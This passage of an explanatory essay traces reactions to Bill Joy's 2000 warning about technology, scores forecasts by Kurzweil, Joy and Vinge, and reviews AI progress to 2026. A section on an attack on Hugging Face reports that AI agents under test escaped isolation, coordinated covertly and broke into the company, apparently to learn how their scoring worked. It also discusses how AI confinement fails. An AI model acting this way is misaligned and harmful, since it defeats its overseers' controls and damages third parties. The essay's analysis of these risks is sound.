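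The essay also drew wide press coverage. Wired reported that, according to the *Times* of London, people were comparing it to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. The Australian writer Damien Broderick saw Joy interviewed on national television in Australia that April. In *Bill Joy's Fears*, Kilty (2000) noted that *Brill's Content*, a magazine about the media, had put Joy on its influence list for the year, then explained why the essay had disappointed him. Interest continued, and the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001) brought Joy and Kurzweil together for a recorded discussion that December.

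Joy expected less from his own industry. scot (2000) reposted a *Wired* report from that April in which Joy said people are "not very good about reacting to something that hasn't happened yet". In 2001 he said the high-tech world had responded little. The letters partly contradict this, since some came from the head of the software company Novell and from researchers or engineers at Microsoft, Adobe and Hewlett-Packard. But none of these people offered to stop any work, which is what Joy had asked for.

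### Brown and Duguid's missing society

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, replied to Joy on 13 April. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argued that optimists and pessimists both make the mistake of focusing on technology and leaving out people. Governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements all shape technology and are changed by it.

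Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In the 1950s enthusiasts promised a small reactor in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse, but neither came. Environmentalists, protesters, worried scientists, regulators, treaties and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed the industry "to a crawl". Brown and Duguid thought the same was happening to genetic engineering. A year earlier it had seemed unstoppable, but since then the agricultural company Cargill had faced protests against its patents, Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds, and consumers were boycotting modified foods.

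Brown and Duguid also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Joy's argument had gone from genetic engineering to a white plague, from computer simulations to runaway nanotechnology, and from a replicating peptide to a robot species. Brown and Duguid thought each of these steps was extremely large and expected regulation and diversions along the way. They argued that robots in particular had no social life, through which people learn language and common sense. Robots would remain a metaphor for society, rather than a threat to it, until they could join a union, pass a law or "survive a committee meeting". This argument answers only Joy's fear of robots, since a plague could do harm without a social life.

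Brown and Duguid ended by comparing Joy to Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would bring starvation, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society. They believed that both men had helped prevent these futures because people heard their warnings and acted. They called such forecasts "self-unfulfilling prophecies" and were grateful to Joy for making one. Their conclusion is kinder to him than their title suggests. It also implies that if society protects itself partly by listening to warnings, its past success is no reason to ignore new ones.

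The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because a reactor in every home would have been heavy, dangerous and expensive even without protests. The industry that did develop was easy to restrain because power stations are large, few and visible, and need licences and special fuel. Joy, however, feared technologies that would need no large facilities or rare materials. Genetic engineering also proved harder to slow than Brown and Duguid expected. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of modified crops in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019. Protest changed where they grew these crops and which ones they chose, but didn't stop the spread, so it fits only the claim that society redirects technology.

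People living near Three Mile Island and Chernobyl could also learn from the accidents there in 1979 and 1986, but Joy was thinking of a single failure that society might not survive. Suppose social controls stop 99 of every 100 attacks. That is an excellent record if each successful attack does limited damage, and people can tighten the controls after each one. But if one successful attack could end civilisation, the chance of stopping 69 attacks in a row is only about half (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5).

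Brown and Duguid could reply that society sometimes acts before harm occurs. They mentioned the millennium bug, a fault in computer programs that stored years as two digits, which programmers repaired before 2000. Larry Smarr, a computer scientist, offered a better example in his letter to Wired. At Asilomar in California in 1975, molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, although the odds of a disaster seemed very remote. But nobody was trying to make those experiments go wrong, and everyone knew when the millennium bug would cause trouble. Brown and Duguid therefore answer much of Joy's fear about commerce and accidents, but much less of his fear of a lone attacker, who could avoid the institutions their argument relied on.

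### Critics who doubted the machines

Other critics rejected forecasts that Joy and Kurzweil shared. Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", attacked what he called cybernetic totalism, the beliefs that people and the world are computing systems and that computers will become the dominant form of intelligence. He thought software was too "brittle" for that, and wrote that making a computer do a complex job reliably, without crashes or security breaches, was "essentially impossible". If he was right, hardware could keep improving without bringing the future either man predicted much closer.

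Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, pointed again to the complex software in aircraft and hospitals, which rarely broke down. He thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulties of today's work. In his example, biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. But if the amount read doubles every year, the whole genome takes between 13 and 14 years. The example is a good one for jobs of known size, such as reading the chemical letters of a genome, but nobody could say what fraction of intelligence programmers had already written.

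Kurzweil also made a concession that helps Lanier. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a given sum buys doubled every year. His evidence was that three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, productivity rose about fourteenfold, doubling every six and a half years, which fits his estimate. At these rates, productivity would grow 32-fold (2⁵) over thirty years, while hardware would grow about a billionfold (2³⁰).

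Kurzweil's timetable therefore couldn't depend on people writing intelligence line by line. He relied instead on copying the brain's methods and on self-organising programs, and he expected the software around 2030, ten years after the hardware. He thought nonbiological intelligence would dominate by perhaps 2040 or 2050. Lanier had shown that faster chips weren't enough, but not that these methods would fail.

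Raj Reddy, who founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, made an economic objection at a conference there on 19 October 2000. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reports that he said none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society wouldn't invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. But society need never make that decision, because Moravec planned to start with a robot vacuum cleaner and improve it over several decades. Customers would only have to want a machine slightly better than the last one, and their purchases could pay for the next stage.

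Joy took part in the same conference through a recorded interview and repeated his call for limits. He compared the new technologies to nuclear weapons that people might keep in the garage and use "when they have a bad day". The magazine wrote that the speakers had missed a third possibility, that the intelligent machine might be a failure. It noted that another speaker, the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985.

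George Gilder, whose conference had brought Joy and Kurzweil together, also criticized the essay. In 2001 he and Richard Vigilante published "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!" in the conservative magazine *The American Spectator*. They feared that relinquishment would give governments a new excuse to control the economy, and they doubted that the self-replicating machines Joy described were feasible. Kurzweil also opposed broad relinquishment, but he defended Joy's view that such machines were feasible.

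Kurzweil had good reason not to dismiss the danger Joy described, because his hopes and Joy's fears depended on much the same machines. If nobody can build nanomachines that destroy living tissue, it is harder to believe that anyone can build nanomachines that repair it cell by cell. Gilder and Vigilante could dismiss the danger without seriously weakening their own position, but Kurzweil would have had to give up much of the future he was promising.

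### Dyson and Garreau

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought Joy was worried about too many technologies. He wrote to Wired that the real dangers came from biotechnology, and that any self-reproducing robot would use the more powerful designs biologists were discovering. He trusted biologists to handle the danger because they had once voluntarily paused their DNA research, which he thought far more responsible than the physicists' conduct thirty years earlier. He thought the answer was to build trust between people who disagreed, and that Joy's article was more likely to build distrust.

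Dyson returned to the subject in February 2003 with "The Future Needs Us!", a review in The New York Review of Books of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, in which swarms of nanomachines escape from a laboratory in the Nevada desert and hunt people. Dyson objected that the smaller a flying machine is, the more the air slows it down. He calculated that a nanorobot could move at no more than about a tenth of an inch per second, too slow to catch a running person. His objection doesn't rule out gray goo, however, because the replicators in Freitas's calculations drifted on the wind.

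Dyson took engineered diseases much more seriously. He compared the fear of them with the fear of dangerous books in the seventeenth century, when the poet John Milton argued against making printers obtain a licence before publishing. Dyson thought the earlier fear was reasonable, because religious ideas had helped cause terrible wars, but that Milton was still right to defend freedom. The comparison is a useful warning about the harm censorship can do. But people can answer a bad book after it appears and readers can reject what it says, while someone who catches a disease has no such choice.

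In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the *Washington Post* reporter Joel Garreau turned the dispute into three scenarios. Kurzweil represented Heaven, in which technology conquers disease and death, and Joy represented Hell, in which it destroys humanity. Garreau based the third, Prevail, largely on Lanier's ideas. In this scenario, people muddle through as they have before, technology doesn't determine the outcome, and the best measure of progress is how well people connect with one another rather than how fast their computers run.

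Garreau's example was United Airlines Flight 93, one of the four planes hijacked on 11 September 2001. Its passengers learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field before reaching its target. This supports Brown and Duguid's argument, because ordinary people with good communications worked out a response faster than the government did. But the passengers knew what the hijackers intended only because the other three planes had already struck, so Garreau's Prevail scenario, like Brown and Duguid's argument, works best when society can survive the first attack.

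### Effects on nanotechnology policy

Wired claimed in July 2000 that members of Congress and President Clinton's inner circle had joined the debate, but named none of them. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the main American programme, can't have been a response to Joy's essay, because Clinton announced it on 21 January 2000, about two months before the essay came out. The plan published that February already included money to study nanotechnology's effects on society.

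The essay did affect what people discussed once the programme had begun. In September 2000 the National Science Foundation held a workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology. The organisers thought Joy's argument needed an answer, and their report, published the next year, included a version of Brown and Duguid's critical reply. But the government continued to expand the research, raising annual spending on the programme from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.2 billion in 2005.

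In April 2003 the science committee of the House of Representatives held a hearing on the same subject. Kurzweil testified about relinquishment and proposed his narrower version. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute also spoke, and the political theorist Langdon Winner recommended panels of ordinary citizens. That December, President George W. Bush signed a law providing for such panels. It also ordered a study of responsible development that was to cover self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and artificial intelligence.

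This list looks a lot like Joy's essay, and it's the best evidence that the dispute reached American law. But it also matches the Foresight guidelines, which Drexler and his colleagues had begun drafting before Joy wrote, and the committee had heard directly from Peterson and Kurzweil. Joy probably helped make Congress willing to listen to them, but the wording could easily have come from others. The study committed the government only to learning more, as Merkle had wanted, and not to giving anything up.

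The calls for a moratorium also had several causes. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organisation, proposed one on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. It warned about self-replication, but its more immediate concern was that companies were already selling products containing nanoparticles that nobody had properly tested for toxicity. That concern did not depend on Joy's forecasts being right. No government adopted a general moratorium on nanotechnology.

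Drexler thought public alarm had harmed his field. In "Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding" (2004), he argued that the leaders of the American programme feared public concern would threaten their budgets, so they tried to exclude his kind of molecular machinery from the field. Smalley's complaint about frightened children shows that at least one prominent scientist linked public fear to the case against assemblers. But Smalley also had chemical objections, and the programme's leaders may have found those convincing. If Drexler was right, Joy's essay helped to discourage research on assemblers without any agreement to relinquish them, and left fewer people studying the dangers Joy had described.

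## What did each side predict, and what has happened?

Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy all gave dates, so many of their claims can now be compared with events. They also warned about what could happen if certain machines or weapons arrived, and the passing of any one date does not refute those warnings.

| Author and year | Claim | Date given | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came earlier or later than this | 2005 to 2030 | It didn't come before 2005, and the later limit is still ahead |
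| Kurzweil, 1999 | Most portable computers have no keyboard | 2009 | Right within a few years, as touchscreen phones and tablets spread |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | People commonly use telephones that translate speech | 2009 | The first apps had just appeared, and common use came later |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Telephone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes | 2019 | Wrong |
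| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 of computing matches a human brain | 2019 or 2020 | Wrong, by his own estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Life expectancy grows by more than a year every year | 2011 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Computers reach human-level intelligence and pass the Turing test | 2029 | Open, though AI has passed short versions of the test |
| Joy, 2000 | Molecular electronics becomes enormously lucrative | 2010 | Wrong |
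| Joy, 2000 | The breakthrough to assemblers is quite likely | 2020 | It hasn't happened |
| Joy, 2000 | Computers are powerful enough for an intelligent robot | 2030 | Open |
| Joy, 2000 | Knowledge alone will let small groups cause mass destruction | None (conditional warning) | No such attack so far |
| Joy, 2000 | Replicating assemblers could destroy the biosphere | None (conditional warning) | Untested, because nobody has built one |
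| Vinge, 1993 | Humanity might die out after superhuman machines arrive | None (conditional warning) | Untested |

### Kurzweil grades himself

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (October 2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 forecasts for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The first two groups gave him a score of 86 per cent.

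Kurzweil used "essentially correct" to mean that a forecast would probably come true within a year or two of its date. He thought this was fair because he had made his forecasts by decade, while his critics expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He gave the example of a film he was making, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case he would lose a bet on the date, but he thought his vision of the future would still have been right.

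That is a reasonable defence of his general picture, but it doesn't suit his reason for forecasting. In the same review, he says he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his products to fit the world that existed when he finished them. An error of a few years matters a great deal for that purpose.

Kurzweil also read his own words generously. He had forecast that people would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, including rings and earrings. He marked this correct, partly because people pinned iPods to their blouses and could buy jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets, although a computer carried in a pocket isn't embedded in the jacket. He had a better answer to critics who said that translating telephones didn't exist, since several translation apps went on sale in 2009. Those apps didn't make such telephones common,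 but they showed that he was nearly right.

Kurzweil had reasons to want a high score. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* pointed out that his businesses depended on his credibility as a forecaster. One of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the 2009 forecasts wrong. The magazine singled out Kurzweil's forecast of continued economic expansion that year, when the world was in a deep recession.

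### Other people's grades

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. Nine people rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group did the same through Youtopia, a website that gave volunteers points for their work.

Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told them to judge each statement as of 2019, ignoring how trivial it was and any effects of COVID-19. The last instruction mattered because two failed forecasts, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, came true for a while in 2020. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports results much worse than those for 2009.

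| Who graded | Year of the forecasts | Number of statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (and 12% partly correct) |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The scores differ partly because the graders divided the forecasts differently. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would use intelligent roads for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which makes Kurzweil half right. Someone who counted both parts as one forecast would probably have marked it wrong. Graders also disagreed about how widespread something must be to count as "common". Some volunteers may not have known about the latest products,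 and Kurzweil may have thought those products were more popular than they were.

Kurzweil's measured accuracy also depends on which list of forecasts is used. Fourmilab (2011) noted that many forecasts in the main text of his book are more ambitious than those in the timeline at the back. The programmer Dan Luu graded a list of Kurzweil's forecasts from Wikipedia and found only 7 per cent accurate.

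None of these percentages accounts for how difficult the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mostly for very conservative predictions and for betting against other people's bad ones. For 2019, the volunteers gave their highest rating to Kurzweil's forecast that a human underclass would still be an issue. They also gave a high rating to a forecast that was much harder to make in 1999, that people would use almost unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. I think that judgement is fair for 2009, but it seems a little generous given the 2019 results.

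The volunteers unanimously rejected five of Kurzweil's 2019 statements, all about virtual reality. One predicted virtual touch so convincing that people would prefer it even when their partner was nearby. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition and machine translation, for example, did become good, though only shortly before 2019.

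Some readers suggested that Kurzweil is usually right but early. If his forecasts come true ten years late, most of those for 2019 should hold by 2029. If technology moves at half the speed he expected, they should hold by 2039, and his forecasts for 2029 should not hold until 2059. Both possibilities would make the 2009 forecasts come true in 2019, so those forecasts can't be used to decide between them.

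### A brain for $1,000

In an article for Scientific American, Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would at least match the brain's processing power by around 2020, and that an average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains by 2029. In September 2020 Nvidia began selling a $699 graphics card that did about 30 trillion ordinary calculations a second. Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 20,000 trillion a second, nearly 700 times as many. Koza's lower estimate for the brain was about 34 times the card's speed.

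A $999 card that Nvidia released in January 2025 does about 56 trillion calculations a second. Kurzweil's curve put $1,000 of computing in 2000 at 2.5 billion, so computing power grew about 22,500-fold in 25 years, doubling every 21 months. This is closer to the 18 months that Joy assumed than to Kurzweil's 12. However, Nvidia also advertises that the card can do about 1,800 trillion of the very simple operations that AI programs can use. If those count, computing power has grown about 720,000-fold, close to the millionfold increase that Joy predicted by 2030.

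Luu blames Kurzweil's misses on his habit of looking at the shape of a curve without studying what produced it. For years, smaller transistors had allowed chips to run faster without using more power per unit of area. Semiconductor engineers knew around 2000 that this was about to end, and Luu recalls university courses teaching it. Kurzweil expected the doublings to speed up just as one of their main causes was disappearing.

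### Still waiting for longer life

Kurzweil's life expectancy forecast failed for similar reasons. In 2001 he said life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu found the gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Part of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

Kurzweil meant the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth. If people had gained a year every year after 2011, a 65-year-old American in 2023 could have expected to live at least 12 years longer than one in 2011. The actual gain was less than half a year. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) cites another missed prediction, Kurzweil's 2009 claim that by 2024, the year he turned 76, technology could return him to a biological age of 40.

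In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He also expected that by around 2030, people who looked after their health would start gaining a year of life expectancy for each year that passed. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, he put this in the early 2030s.

Luu complains that Kurzweil moves this last date back by more than a year every year. That was true between 2001, when he predicted 2011, and 2016, when he predicted 2029. Since then the date has moved more slowly, from thirteen years away in 2016 to about six in 2024, so his current forecast will soon be testable.

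### Joy's deadlines

Joy's forecast about molecular electronics was wrong, mainly because manufacturers kept improving silicon after 2010. Computing power kept growing, as he expected, but without the technology he was counting on. Molecular electronics also had a scandal in 2002, when an inquiry at Bell Labs found that the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön had falsified data, including results on transistors made from single layers of molecules.

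Without the profits that Joy thought would pay for other nanotechnology, it's less surprising that assemblers didn't arrive by 2020. He had called the breakthrough only "quite likely", so its absence doesn't refute him, but it is evidence that his estimate was too high.

In *Wired*'s fifteenth-anniversary issue in 2008, Lucas Graves revisited Joy's essay and wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were still not advanced enough for the future Joy feared. He was correct, but this did little to test Joy's predictions because none of their deadlines had passed. As of late 2026, two of the three deadlines have passed, and neither prediction came true on time. The remaining prediction, about computing power, always had the best evidence.

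### "So Vernor, are we on schedule?"

Vinge kept his dates but seriously considered how he might be wrong. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, from February 2007, described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software for a mind. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts would wander around retirement homes asking where the Singularity was. Vinge said an early sign would be large software projects failing so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers would then stop wanting faster hardware they couldn't use, and Moore's law would end even if physics allowed it to continue.

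Vinge then sketched three futures without a Singularity. In the first, countries return to threatening one another with huge nuclear arsenals, and civilisation ends in a single afternoon. In the second, a golden age, the population declines peacefully and everyone lives well. In the third, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared that the third was much more plausible than the golden age. Joy had dismissed the idea of escaping the danger by leaving Earth, but Vinge thought self-sufficient settlements in space were humanity's best hope for long-term survival.

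In a July 2010 talk, Vinge said friends were asking whether the Singularity was on schedule. He said he still considered it the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, and he kept to his original dates. He died in March 2024, with the question still open.

Vinge's signs of failure mostly haven't appeared. Programmers found a way to use faster hardware, by training large neural networks, and demand for chips has soared as a result. His signs of an approaching Singularity match events better. In 1993, he expected automation to replace increasingly high-level work, and AI companies now use AI to write much of their code. The Age of Failed Dreams looks much less likely than it did in 2007, though that doesn't prove a Singularity is coming.

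### Kapor's bet and the Turing test

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes the forecast in Kurzweil's 2005 book that computers would pass by the end of the 2020s. Kurzweil had already bet on this in 2002, when he and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, put up $20,000. Kapor wins if no computer has passed by 2029. The money will go, with interest, to a foundation of the winner's choice.

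Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran controlled versions of the test and published the results as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36 per cent of the time without that instruction. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would have picked it about 50 per cent of the time, so GPT-4.5 with its persona seemed more human to them than the real people did.

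The rules of the bet are much stricter. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. It must also do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem. A program that convinces a student for five minutes may give itself away in two hours, for example by losing track of what it said earlier or by showing more knowledge than a person would have.

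No computer is known to have won under these rules. Kurzweil's chances still look good, because AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4.5 and he has until 2029. But a win would prove less than he expected when he made the bet. GPT-4.5 did well only when it was given the right persona, so the test partly measures acting. A machine could also fail because it was obviously cleverer than any person.

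### Longer tasks and harder problems

In both his 2007 and 2010 talks, Vinge defined the Singularity in terms of minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, which is more than passing for human. No machine is known to surpass people this broadly, but AI has improved quickly by several measures.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026 METR corrected its figures for recent models, lowering them by up to a fifth. In May it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, a length at which it considers measurements from its current tasks unreliable. The total increase since GPT-4 is about eight doublings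 in three years. However, models still fail half the time on tasks of the measured length, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

AI has also solved mathematical problems that were meant to be extremely hard for it. QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reports that the best model scored about 5 per cent on the hardest level of the FrontierMath test in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version.

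Another test, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software it uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. The foundation did not claim that Astra had human-level general intelligence.

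These results make Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level intelligence much more believable than his record on hardware and medicine suggests. But the *Scientific American* article predicted machines with the full range of human skills, including physical movement, which none of these tests measures.

### Does AI research now speed itself up?

Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity depend on machines that improve machines. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was "starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But people still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate.

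OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to study. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

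Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had stopped improving on real research tasks.

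If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, progress should be getting faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI ability into one index. The best score on it rose faster after April 2024 than before, but since September 2024 it has risen steadily by about 14 points a year. AI may not be helping much yet, or it may be helping while the remaining research gets harder, so that the two effects cancel out. Kurzweil assumed in his model that the research wouldn't get harder.

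The steady index is therefore good evidence that there has been no runaway so far. It is weak evidence about the next few years, because most of the rise Anthropic reported happened in 2026 and may take time to affect finished models.

### Does knowledge alone suffice?

Joy warned that people would be able to use the new technologies for mass destruction with knowledge alone. The closest event since then came in the autumn of 2001, when anthrax letters posted in the United States killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors charged him. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle the question. If the FBI was right, the attack shows the harm one expert can do, but he had years of training and access to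 dangerous material, and anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person.

AI could in principle give such knowledge to people without the training. Hong and colleagues tested part of this idea in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Some could use the internet and AI language models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

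The trial is evidence against Joy's claim that knowledge "alone" would be enough. Nearly everyone had the information they needed and still failed, presumably because laboratory work also takes practical skill. But the group with AI did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. Nine novices, about 6 per cent, finished the tasks. That success rate would matter if thousands of people were trying to do harm, although making a weapon takes much more than completing laboratory exercises.

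The models in the trial are also out of date. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors already have money and equipment, whereas Joy was most worried about individuals who don't. Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. No published trial has shown whether the 2026 models help novices do laboratory work.

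### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

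This was a serious loss of control, but it wasn't self-replication, which would require an agent to copy its model to other computers and run it there. OpenAI had started the agents for its test, and the attack grew as more of them joined it. METR's account describes coordination among 700 agents, which can be dangerous without any copying.

The attack fits Vinge's argument about confinement better. The agents got out with far less of a speed advantage than he gave his imagined prisoner. Their escape also supports Joy's complaint that engineers overestimate their ability to design reliable systems, especially because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had good reason to expect an attempt. It doesn't show that confinement is impossible, because OpenAI can strengthen the isolation.

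### What can survival show?

No catastrophe of the kind Joy feared has happened in the 26 years since his essay. How reassuring that is depends on how large the risk was supposed to be. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 26 years would be only about 6 per cent (0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.065), so the absence of one is strong evidence against a risk that high. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one would be 77 per cent, so its absence is hardly surprising.

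If Leslie's 30 per cent risk of extinction applies to a century and the annual risk is constant, it comes to about 0.36 per cent a year, and the chance of surviving the first 26 years is 91 per cent. People who accepted Leslie's figure in 2000 should therefore have expected humanity to survive to 2026. Joy also expected the danger to grow as the technologies improved, which would make survival in the early years even weaker evidence about the overall risk.

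Extinction would also leave nobody to record it, so every generation that looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was large or small. Smaller catastrophes would leave witnesses, so we can learn more from their absence.

Vinge made the related point in his 2007 talk that doctors learn which habits are dangerous by following thousands of people for decades, but humanity has "essentially one experiment" to observe. He thought people had largely forgotten how close that experiment came to failing between 1970 and 1990, when tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days.

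The years since 2000 also haven't tested most of what Joy feared. Nobody has built an assembler or a robot that can reproduce itself, so the lack of disasters involving them isn't evidence that people could control them. But thousands of laboratories have used genetic engineering throughout this period without causing a known catastrophe. That is evidence that ordinary research can be safe, though not that anyone could stop a deliberate attack.
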